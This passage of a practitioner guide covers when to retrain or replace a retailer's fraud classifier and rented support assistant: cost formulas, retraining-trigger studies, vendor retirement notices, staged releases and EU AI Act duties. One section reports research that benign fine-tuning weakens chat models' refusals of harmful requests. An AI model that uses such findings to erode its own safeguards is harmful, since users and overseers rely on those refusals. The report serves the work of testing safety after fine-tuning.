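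average weekly cost = c/T + dT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + d/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/d)

If a retrain costs €30,000, the best interval is √(60,000/400), or about 12 weeks. If it costs €5,000, the best interval is five weeks.

The estimates don't have to be very accurate. At 12 weeks, retraining and ageing together cost about €4,900 a week, and halving or doubling the interval raises that cost by only 25%. If losses grow twice as fast as the retailer thinks, the 12-week interval costs only about 6% more than the best interval.

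Late labels add the same weekly cost however often the retailer retrains, so they don't change the best interval. Because payment disputes can take 90 days, a classifier trained only on settled cases is already about 13 weeks out of date when it is released. This adds €5,200 a week (13 × €400). Getting reliable labels four weeks sooner would save €1,600 a week.

The formula assumes that accuracy declines steadily and that retraining fully restores it, so it is a poor guide for a model that works well for a year and then fails. It also assumes that the classifier will stay in use. Retraining after 12 weeks saves about €4,900 a week, so it takes about six weeks to pay for itself. The retailer should not retrain the classifier if it plans to replace it next month.

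### Four rules

A team can use the break-even formula to set a fixed retraining interval. It can also retrain when a drift alarm goes off, when errors pass a set limit, or when the expected cost of waiting exceeds the cost of retraining.

| Rule | Best case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Decay is steady and labels arrive late | Wastes money when nothing changes and reacts late to sudden changes |
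| Drift alarm | New kinds of cases appear long before their outcomes are known | Reacts to harmless changes and can miss slow ones |
| Performance limit | Labels are plentiful and arrive quickly | Reacts to chance if the limit is tight, or too late if labels are slow |
| Comparison of costs | The team can price its errors and has records of how earlier models aged | Goes wrong if the forecasts or prices are wrong |

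*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the first three rules in a study with 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiments, a simple classifier handled 10,000 artificial cases, and the relationship between inputs and correct answers changed halfway through. Each rule could use at most 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The drift alarm used ADWIN to monitor the classifier's errors, and the performance limit was an error rate of 27% over the last 200 cases. The table shows accuracy after the change for classifiers that were not updated between retrains.

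| Rule | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Performance limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining at a fixed interval clearly worked best when the change was abrupt or gradual. When the right answers switched back and forth, the other two rules did slightly better because they could react to each switch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fixed interval also had the best average on real data about network intrusions and loan defaults, though Dasari had only three versions of each data stream.

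The performance limit tended to use up its retrains before anything had changed. When new models took effect quickly, it triggered 11.7 retrains on average before an abrupt change and none afterwards. The limit was probably too tight, because 27% is only about one standard error (three percentage points for 200 cases) above the normal error rate of about 24%. The result is stronger evidence against tight limits than against performance limits in general. ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its retrains when the change was gradual.

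Dasari also varied the delay between the decision to retrain and the release of the new model, during which no other retrain could start. After an abrupt change, a long delay raised accuracy under the performance-limit rule from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it stopped the rule from wasting retrains so quickly. A team can get the same benefit by setting a minimum wait between retrains.

But a long delay can also disrupt a fixed schedule. With retrains planned every 500 cases and a delay of 520 cases, every second retraining date was missed. If the retailer needs six weeks to train, test and approve a new classifier, a five-week schedule becomes a ten-week one.

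The choice of retraining rule made no meaningful difference when the classifier learned a little from every new case. Even never retraining did as well as the other rules. However, this simulation supplied the right answer immediately after every prediction, so the result may not hold for the fraud classifier.

Dasari tried to use real fraud data, a set of 590,000 transactions. Between the first and second halves, 190 of the 428 input features shifted, but the classifier's performance did not consistently fall. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the errors so volatile that ADWIN used up all its retrains on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. The retailer's data are probably similar, so a drift alarm alone shouldn't be enough to start a retrain.

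### CARA

None of these three rules directly accounts for whether a new model would help enough to justify its cost. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a property firm that uses a model to predict house prices. If studio flat prices change but customers ask only about mansions, the data has drifted, yet retraining would do little for those customers.

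Their Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) works as follows:

1. For each new question, look at recent cases with known answers and measure how often the model gets them wrong, giving more weight to cases that resemble the question.
2. Subtract the same measure for the data on which the model was trained. The difference, added up over all questions, is the staleness cost.
3. Express the cost of retraining in the same unit, for example as a number of errors.
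4. Use past data to find the settings that would have given the lowest total cost, and apply them from then on.

The subtraction matters because a higher error rate doesn't always mean that a model is out of date. Customers may have started to ask harder questions, and a new model would get those wrong too.

One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a limit, another when the total staleness cost since the last retrain passes a limit, and a third at the fixed interval that would have worked best in the past. The version that uses the total is closely related to the break-even formula. Under steady decay, the extra loss adds up to dT²/2 after T weeks, which equals the retraining cost c when T = √(2c/d). A simple version of the rule is therefore to retrain once the extra loss since the last retrain reaches the cost of retraining.

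For the fraud classifier, this gives 12 weeks if decay is steady and less if it speeds up. The rule responds slowly to a sudden jump in losses, though. If losses rise overnight by €6,000 a week and stay at that level, the rule doesn't trigger retraining for five weeks, and by then the retailer has lost another €30,000.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on three real datasets, using the first quarter of each to choose the settings. They compared it with an "oracle" that is given all future data and can therefore find the lowest-cost schedule. The table shows how much more each method cost than the oracle, averaged over a range of retraining costs. DDM is a drift detector that monitors the error rate.

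| Dataset | CARA, current limit | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest types | 26% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained 20 times, while this version of CARA and the oracle each retrained about 2.4 times on average. CARA lost some accuracy by retraining less often. Its models were right 68% of the time, compared with 72% for ADWIN and 73% for DDM. The comparison of total cost also favours CARA because it includes CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of a count of actual errors.

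### Forecasting the cost of waiting

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, count actual errors and try to predict how many more there will be. They begin with a cost ratio,

α = c/(eN)

where c is the cost of a retrain, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions in each period. For the retailer, α is 30,000/(20 × 20,000) = 0.075, so a retrain costs as much as getting 7.5% of one week's decisions wrong. In these units, the total cost of a schedule is α times the number of retrains, plus the sum of the error rates in all periods.

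Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), decides at the start of each period:

1. It collects the error rates of past models on data from later periods. The experiments began with only 21 such results.
2. It fits a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the time between them and the size of recent shifts in the inputs. This also gives a forecast for models that don't exist yet.
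3. It estimates the total cost over the remaining periods if the team retrains now and if it keeps the current model. Each estimate is a range of possible costs.
4. It recommends retraining if the 95th percentile of the cost, a figure that the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time, is lower with a retrain than without one.

In a separate comparison on six datasets, using this cautious figure gave lower costs than using the median on five of them.

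Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven datasets. Two were artificial, and the others covered electricity prices, flight delays, Yelp reviews, game reviews and wildlife photos. They calculated the total cost over eight periods for different values of α, from free retraining to retraining too expensive to ever be worthwhile. They reported the area under the cost curve, so lower figures are better.

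| Dataset | UPF | Best CARA version | Best drift detector | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.81 | 2.42 |
| Flight delays | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| Wildlife photos | 3.05 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 2.50 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly ahead on the seventh, flight delays. On electricity prices, UPF closed almost half the gap between the best version of CARA and perfect foresight. On the Yelp reviews, UPF's lead was negligible. CARA's lead over the best drift detector on electricity prices was only about 3%, far less than in the test by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis. However, the way they counted costs was not the only difference between the two experiments.

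UPF adjusts to the cost of retraining, which drift detectors can't do. On the electricity data, when that cost was high (α = 0.9), UPF almost never retrained, and the best choice with perfect foresight was never to retrain. When the cost was low (α = 0.1), UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. Perfect foresight would have led to 5.6 retrains and 83% accuracy, so UPF retrained too rarely, but its overall cost was still lower than that of the other methods.

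A team doesn't need to know α exactly. On the game reviews, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the assumed α was far from the true one.

Regol and colleagues also give a limit that can rule out retraining altogether. Let L be the most that one extra period of newer training data can change the error rate. Over T periods, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrains, and if this is below one, the team shouldn't retrain. For the retailer, L is 0.001 and √(0.075/0.001) is about 8.7, so a classifier that will be in use for only eight weeks needs no retraining. The limit is conservative, because if decay is steady, a new classifier has to stay in use for more than 17 weeks before even one retrain is worthwhile.

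These results may not carry over to every product. All seven tasks were classification, six of them used small models, and labels were available after each period. The experiments also weighted all errors equally, whereas the retailer loses much more from missing a €200 fraud than from briefly delaying an honest customer. The retailer could start with the cumulative rule, which needs fewer assumptions, and try UPF once it has records from several versions of the classifier.

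### Why the evidence on schedules conflicts

In Dasari's tests, a fixed interval usually beat the alarms. Katz (2026), of Airbnb, found the opposite in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*. Katz ran a shadow model that kept learning while the deployed model stayed frozen, and measured the gap between them. In simulations with changing data, retraining when this gap passed a limit had lower costs than the best fixed interval in all 72 test conditions, by about a third on average. Its advantage over a CUSUM was only 2.5%.

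The results most likely disagree because the alarms were tuned differently. Katz set the limits for the gap and the CUSUM using many simulated histories that resembled the test data, while Dasari's performance limit was barely above the noise. Dasari also allowed only a fixed number of retrains, so an early false alarm could leave none for later. A team with years of labelled history can probably tune an alarm well enough to beat a schedule, but a team with a new product should start with the schedule.

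More elaborate methods are not always better. Katz also tried converting the gap into an expected loss and retraining when the next period's loss exceeded the cost of a retrain. This version did worse than the CUSUM in 66 of the 72 conditions. One weakness is that the rule counts only one period of benefit, although a new model keeps saving money for longer. If the retailer's weekly extra loss grew by €400 each week, it would wait 75 weeks for that loss to reach €30,000.

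Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to choose between updating a model and waiting. On flight delays, it updated the model in 1.6% of periods and scored better than a schedule that updated it in 9.9%. But all the models were close to guessing, so the result is weak evidence about useful ones. The program made about 169 updates when the researchers rewarded gains in accuracy and about eight when they rewarded gains in F1, a score that depends on how well the model finds the less common delayed flights. Since fraud is rare too, the retailer shouldn't use plain accuracy to decide when to retrain.

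### Triggers that are not statistical

Sometimes the team knows that the classifier is out of date before any indicator changes. Suppose the red team finds that false claims that a parcel was stolen from the doorstep almost always get a low fraud score. Few customers may have made such claims yet, so the error rate looks normal. The retailer could retrain the classifier on examples of them, much as OpenAI did with its Atlas browser agent. But it should first check whether a simple rule, such as requiring a delivery photo, would solve the problem at lower cost.

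The team knows in advance when a new product or policy will launch, so it can prepare. When the return period falls from 60 days to 30, a refund request on day 40 changes from ordinary to suspicious. The team may be able to correct the labels on old cases and have a new classifier ready when the policy takes effect. If the company starts selling furniture, the team can't do this, because there are no past furniture refunds to learn from and the first disputes will take months to settle. Until then, staff could review all large furniture refunds.

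A legal change can require a new model even if the old one still performs well. If a new law bars the retailer from using a customer's age in fraud decisions, the classifier must stop using it by the legal deadline, whatever the result of the break-even formula. The team must also check whether other inputs, such as the date a customer opened an account, reveal much the same information.

For the rented model, the most common trigger of this kind is probably a notice that the vendor will withdraw the current version. The retailer cannot keep the old model, so it should start testing replacements when the notice arrives.

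### A sample trigger policy

The retailer can combine the rules, using the 12-week interval as a regular check and the other triggers for problems that can't wait. The minimum wait runs from the last release. Dasari suggests a similar combination but did not test it, so the retailer should replay the policy on its own past data before adopting it. All figures in this sample are illustrative.

| Condition | Evidence | Minimum wait | Approver | Do not retrain if |
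|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks have passed | Trial classifier tested against the current one | 12 weeks | Fraud manager | The gain won't repay the cost |
| Extra losses reach €30,000 | Settled disputes, random checks, no fault in data or settings | 6 weeks | Fraud manager | A replacement is due within 6 weeks |
| Drift alarm two weeks in a row | Extra checks of the affected cases, trial classifier | 6 weeks | Fraud manager | Errors haven't risen |
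| Red team beats the classifier | Attack works repeatedly and with new wording | None | Fraud manager and security lead | A payment rule stops the attack |
| New product or policy | Launch date, enough labelled cases | None | Fraud manager and product manager | Staff review is cheaper for now |
| Legal change | Written advice and deadline | None | Legal department | The current classifier already complies |

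The trial classifier is a quick version trained on recent data. The team compares it with the current classifier on cases that neither has seen. This shows how much retraining would help, which the team can't tell from a rise in errors alone. If the trial costs €2,000 and the remaining €28,000 is for full testing, review and release, the retailer can afford a trial whenever the evidence is unclear.

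None of these conditions starts a retrain automatically. Vela and colleagues point out that an automated retrain can go wrong in several ways, for example if the model forgets what it learned earlier or if its quality depends on the random numbers used in training. The approver therefore decides each time and records the reasons, even when deciding to wait.

Suppose a student discount attracts thousands of new customers seven weeks after the last release. The average account age drops, and the drift alarm goes off two weeks in a row. Investigators check 200 of the new customers' refunds and find slightly more errors than usual. The trial classifier reduces the overall error rate from 5.4% to 5.3%, which would save €400 a week. Recovering the remaining €28,000 would take 70 weeks at that rate, so the fraud manager keeps the current classifier and looks at it again in week 12.

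## Making and releasing the retrained or replaced model

Retraining is one of six ways to change a feature that is no longer good enough. The list below runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | Fault it repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the retrieved documents | Facts are missing or out of date | A help article gives last year's return period |
| Edit the prompt | The model has the facts but handles them badly | The assistant promises a refund before checking the order |
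| Change a filter or threshold | The model ranks cases correctly, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | The classifier flags too many honest customers |
| Fine-tune the model | The model keeps failing at a narrow task despite clear instructions | The assistant misreads the retailer's product codes |
| Train a new model | The patterns that the old model learned no longer hold | Fraudsters have changed their stories |
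| Change the vendor's model | The rented model lacks an ability, or the vendor is withdrawing it | The assistant can't read photos of damaged goods |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a smaller set of examples.

The team should choose the remedy that takes the least work and removes the cause. For the fraud classifier, the AUC helps the team distinguish a bad threshold from an outdated model. If the classifier wrongly flags twice as many customers as before but its AUC is still 0.90, it still ranks fraudsters above honest customers just as well, and a higher threshold will probably solve the problem. If the AUC has dropped to 0.80, no threshold will restore the old performance.

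A quick remedy can also provide protection during the weeks that a slower one takes. Drawing on their experience at Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that investigators who find an attack the model misses can write a rule to stop it until the model has learned to recognise it. Fraudsters may soon find a way around the rule, so it doesn't replace retraining.

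### Replacing a rented model

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it from scratch, and may not be able to fine-tune it either. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

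Vendors also retire their models, which forces even satisfied customers to switch. The notice periods below come from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sell access to other companies' models.

| Vendor | Notice before retirement | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
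| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Most deployments upgrade automatically unless the customer has turned this off |
| AWS, models launched since September 7, 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version comes out | Requests fail |

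Customers can't always count on the full notice period. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, which gave customers three months' notice instead of the six its policy normally gives for generally available models. Retirement dates can also move later, as when Google Cloud postponed the retirement of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027. Microsoft, however, grants no extensions.

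The shutdown date also depends on where the customer buys the model. OpenAI will switch off fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o together with the original in January 2027, while Microsoft plans to serve fine-tuned versions of the same model until October.

The retailer should therefore plan for about 60 days. If offline tests and prompt changes take two weeks, a trial on copied traffic takes one week and a gradual release takes two weeks, it has three and a half weeks left to deal with anything that goes wrong. It can gain time by testing each likely successor when it comes out instead of waiting for the notice.

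Pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model, protects the assistant from most unannounced changes, but only until that version's retirement date. Microsoft lets customers choose between upgrading when a new default appears, upgrading at retirement and never upgrading. If the retailer chooses never to upgrade, the assistant stops working on the retirement date. Upgrading at retirement keeps it running, but on a model that the retailer may not have tested. For an assistant that pays refunds, an outage might well do less harm than an untested model.

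Staying on an old version can also cost more. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a period of extended access to older models on its platform. This period starts after at least three months of notice, and users should expect higher prices during it, according to AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*.

Pinning doesn't help if a company between the retailer and the vendor switches models. In a forum thread titled *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, Retell AI, which sells AI phone agents, told a customer that it had moved agents from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model before Google's shutdown date. It warned that prompts written for the old model might need adjusting. Another customer replied that Google had since extended the date by five or six months.

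The recommended successor may also be unsuitable. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a migration that had to keep data processing in Canada, but the suggested replacements appeared to be available only elsewhere. Google began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash with processing in Canada on November 9, 2026, so waiting would have worked in this case.

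A new model may reject requests that the old one accepted. Many developers set a parameter called temperature to make answers less random. Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now return an error.

Prompts need retesting too. The length limit that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but Anthropic also applied it to the older Opus 4.6. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's prompt separately on each model and gives instructions written for one model only to that model.

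The retailer should store its prompts and test questions on its own systems. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for both its hosted prompts and its evaluation tools. A customer who kept the only copy with OpenAI could lose the ability to compare an old model with its replacement.

### Choosing the training data

For the fraud classifier, which the retailer can retrain, the team has to decide how far back the training data should go. Recent data reflect how fraudsters behave now, but a short window contains few frauds and may be dominated by one unusual week. *SR-Fraud* (2026) gives weekly counts from a real payment stream:

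| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 48 | 86 | 73 | 38 | 73 | 67 | 90 | 235 | 103 |

A model trained on the last four weeks would have 495 frauds in its training data, almost half of them from week 8. If a single gang caused that burst, the model would learn mostly about that gang's fraud.

A long window of training data has more variety but includes cases that no longer apply, such as refunds from before the return period changed. The team has to relabel these or leave them out.

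The best way to choose a training window is to train copies of the classifier on the 3, 6, 12 and 24 months of settled cases before the most recent settled month, then test them all on that month. The test cases must be newer than the training cases because, with a random split, the classifier could learn from a fraudster's later claims and then be tested on the earlier ones. If the 6-month and 12-month copies do equally well, the longer window is safer because it covers more kinds of fraud.

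The newest 13 weeks of data have few reliable labels, but a team can still use these weeks with a method that Dal Pozzolo and others proposed and Tax and colleagues describe. The team trains one model on investigators' verdicts, which arrive within days, and another on the disputes that come in later.

A retrained classifier may also stop recognising older kinds of fraud. This can happen if the team continues to train the existing classifier only on new cases, because its weights shift to fit them, or if it trains a new classifier on data from a short recent period, which leaves out the old frauds. The loss is dangerous because, according to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to check whether they still fail. The retailer should keep some examples of every known type of fraud in the training data and others in a permanent test.

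Thumbs-up ratings are a poor source of labels for the assistant, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

### Learning from blocked refunds

The classifier also affects its successor's training data, because refused refunds never get a reliable label. Both obvious ways of handling these cases cause problems.

One option is to label every blocked refund as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this as standard practice and points out that it trains the new model on the old model's false alarms. Customers the classifier wrongly blocked become examples of fraudsters, so the next classifier is more likely to block similar people.

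The other is to leave out the blocked cases. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a case at the payments company Stripe, which trained a second fraud model a year after the first, using the same method, inputs and amount of data. The second model performed much worse. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat says not enough to explain the drop. The new model had learned from data collected while the old one was blocking fraud, so much of the most recognisable fraud was missing.

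To address this, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, much as the retailer can do to count wrongly flagged customers. If the share is 5%, each of these payments represents 20, so it gets a weight of 20 in training and testing.

Suppose the retailer's model flags 400 refunds a week, worth €18 each, and the retailer would normally refuse them all. It instead pays a random 5% of them, or 240 over 12 weeks, and 168 turn out to be fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated 3,360 frauds among the 4,800 flagged refunds, so about 70% of the flags were right. The other 1,440 or so belonged to honest customers, and the retailer refused all but 72 of them.

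The sample also shows what share of fraud the classifier catches. If disputes reveal another 840 frauds among refunds the classifier didn't flag, it caught 3,360 of 4,200 frauds, or 80%. Without the exempt sample, the retailer would know about the 840 but not what share of all fraud they represented.

The 168 fraudulent refunds cost €3,024, about a tenth of the price of retraining. For a shop selling laptops, the same sample could be far too expensive, and Tax and colleagues warn that deliberately letting fraud through has a high cost. Stripe reduced the cost by exempting more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model was least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. Each exempted payment is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of exemption. A payment that had a 1% chance counts 100 times, so a few such payments can distort the result.

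The retailer should decide at random once per customer, not once per request. If each request had a separate 5% chance, a fraudster who made 20 flagged requests would have a 64% chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.95²⁰). The retailer should also exclude cases that could harm someone else, such as a refund requested from a hijacked account, even though the sample will then contain no information about them.

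The same problem arises when investigators choose which cases to examine. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted risk. Its model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud no matter how many claims the insurer investigated. The model did learn the pattern when the insurer chose claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk. These were simulations with a simple model, but the fraud manager could easily apply the idea by reserving a few investigations each week for cases with low scores.

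### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning a chat model can make it less safe even if the training examples are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models and sent them harmful requests (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 versions, the share of these requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

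Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with 34% to 59% after LoRA fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions or coding tasks. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. When Cao and colleagues updated all the model's weights instead, it complied with 53% to 84%.

Whether refusals weakened depended heavily on the type of training data. Training with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 resulting versions of the seven main models. Medical exam questions never did so, and school maths problems did so in only one model. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same maths problems, while Cao and colleagues found almost none. The details of the training probably matter as well.

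Chance can also affect how safe a fine-tuned model is. When Cao and colleagues repeated a training run with the same model and data but different random numbers, compliance with harmful requests differed by up to 26 points. A team therefore has to repeat its safety tests after every fine-tune, even a routine update that uses the same training setup.

Tests of the models' internal calculations showed that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But they had become less likely to refuse, which suggests that a repair should focus on restoring refusals rather than reteaching the model what is harmful.

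These models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and a vendor's fine-tuning service may add safeguards. Still, support conversations are more like general instructions than maths problems. If the retailer fine-tuned its assistant on 1,600 of its best conversations, most of which ended with a satisfied customer, the assistant might also become more likely to grant refunds it should refuse.

### Releasing in stages

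A new version should go through inexpensive tests that can't affect customers before any customer uses it. The team sets the conditions for each stage in advance. For some medical devices, a regulator can also approve planned changes beforehand. The conditions here are illustrative.

| Stage | What the team does | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | Runs both versions on 1,400 questions that nobody used for training or for adjusting prompts | More correct answers overall, no new serious errors |
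| Subgroup checks | Compares the versions for each group, with at least 400 questions per group | No group falls below 90% or by more than two points |
| Red-team suite | Replays old attacks and searches for new ones | No repaired weakness has returned |
| Shadow running | Sends the new version a copy of live traffic for a week but doesn't use its output | The changed decisions are mostly improvements |
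| Canary release | Gives the new version to 5% of customers, then 25% | No indicator crosses its alert limit |
| Full release | Gives it to everyone | Indicators stay normal for two weeks |
| Rollback version | Keeps the old version ready | Staff have practised restoring it |
| New baselines | Measures the new version over eight ordinary weeks | Results are good enough to maintain |

During shadow running, the team can save work by reviewing only the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose the old and new fraud classifiers disagree on 600 of a week's 20,000 conversations. On the rest, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their number of errors must come from the 600. Investigators check 200 of these at random and find that the new classifier was right in 120 and the old one in 80. The new classifier therefore makes about 120 fewer errors a week (40/200 × 600),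 though with this sample the true figure could be from about 40 to 200.

The team should also compare how many cases each classifier flags. A retrained classifier may rank customers better but give them higher scores overall, so the old threshold would block many more of them.

Shadow running is less informative for the assistant. The team has to disconnect the refund tool, or customers would get their refunds twice. The shadow version's replies also don't affect the conversation, because customers respond only to the old version. A week of copied traffic does show whether the new model is fast enough at busy times. The *Gemini migration guide* recommends a separate load test to check this before release.

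The canary release is the first chance to see how customers respond to the new model. Each customer should stay with one version for the whole trial, since switching mid-problem would confuse them and make the versions harder to compare. For the fraud classifier, the team has to rely on overrides and complaints, because payment disputes arrive too late to be used in the trial.

Some reactions appear only when people lose the old version. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT during the release of GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the model available there until February 2026.

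### A go or no-go decision

Suppose the vendor announces it will retire the assistant's model in 60 days. The retailer tests the recommended replacement on its frozen set, which contains 400 questions in Spanish and 1,000 others, nearly all in English.

| | Old model correct | New model correct | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 92% | 95% | 55 | 25 |
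| Spanish | 92% | 86% | 12 | 36 |

Both models answered the same questions, so only questions whose result changed affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of changed results. In Spanish, 48 results changed, which gives a standard error of about seven questions. The net loss of 24 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 30 questions in the other languages is also well beyond what chance would plausibly produce.

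The new model fails both subgroup conditions because its accuracy in Spanish is below 90% and has fallen by more than two points. Spanish-speaking customers would get 60 more wrong answers a week. Overall accuracy would still rise from 92% to about 94.6%, because Spanish accounts for only 5% of conversations, and the product manager could argue that 510 fewer customers overall would get a wrong answer each week.

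The retailer can keep Spanish conversations on the old model for now, so the average is a weaker argument than it would be if the retailer had to use one model for everyone.

| Option | Wrong answers a week, other languages | Wrong answers a week, Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model for everyone | 1,520 | 80 | 1,600 |
| New model for everyone | 950 | 140 | 1,090 |
| New model, with Spanish on the old one | 950 | 80 | 1,030 |

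The split has the lowest total and makes no group worse off. The decision is therefore to release the new model for every language except Spanish, provided that it also passes the red-team suite and shadow running.

A canary release alone would probably have missed the problem. With 5% of customers on the new model, it would handle only about 50 Spanish conversations a week and give about seven wrong answers instead of four. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the subgroup checks come earlier and use a larger set of Spanish questions.

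The split can last only until the old model is retired, so the team reads the 36 Spanish answers that got worse. In 27 of them, the new model translated an English help article and confused store credit with a refund. The retailer adds Spanish versions of the articles. Because it used the original questions to design this fix, it tests both models on 400 new Spanish questions. The new model gets 94% right and the old one 92%, so the Spanish conversations can move to the new model too, starting with their own canary release.

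If the repair had failed, the retailer would have had to send all Spanish conversations to staff on the retirement date. Staff already handle about 120 of the 1,000 Spanish conversations each week, and the other 880 would have increased their total workload by more than a third.

### After the full release

The rollback version should include the old prompt, search settings and thresholds as well as the old model. Restoring only the model would create a combination that nobody has tested.

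A retailer that stops using a rented model may lose access to it sooner than expected. On AWS, this can happen after 15 days without use if the model is due for retirement. Running the nightly test set on the old version as well would keep it in use and confirm that it still works. Once the vendor retires it, the retailer needs another fallback, such as a tested model from a different vendor.

The old alert limits are also too loose for a better model. Each week, the assistant's CUSUM chart subtracts a reference value of 36 from the number of wrong answers in a sample of 400, because the old model averaged 32. The new model, at 95% correct, averages 20. If its accuracy fell back to 92%, customers would get 600 more wrong answers a week, but the sample would again average 32 and the chart's running total would stay near zero. On the day of the full release, the team should set a provisional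 reference value from the test results, for example 25, and replace it when the eight baseline weeks are over.

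## What laws and supervisors require after launch

The retailer decides how to monitor, red-team and retrain its support assistant. A company that sells hiring software in the European Union, runs a large bank in the United States or makes medical devices may also have to comply with a law or a supervisor's requirements. These rules specify who must monitor and what records they must keep, but hardly any specify how often to check.

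### Three duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its monitoring duties only on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of what it does in one of the fields listed in the Act's Annex III. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, lists these fields as employment, education, policing, migration, the courts, biometrics, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

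The duties also depend on a company's role. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, that company is the provider and the employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system exists, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the article sets no monitoring interval.

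The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. An employer that uses the ranking tool must:

- monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions and pass relevant findings to the provider
- give competent, trained people the authority to oversee it
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise
- stop using the tool and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or rights

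Article 26 sets no monitoring interval either, but the instructions might. If they call for a monthly comparison of the tool's selection rates for men and women, that check arguably becomes part of the employer's legal duty.

*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. The Act defines these as deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and always within a fixed number of days.

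| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the company becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |

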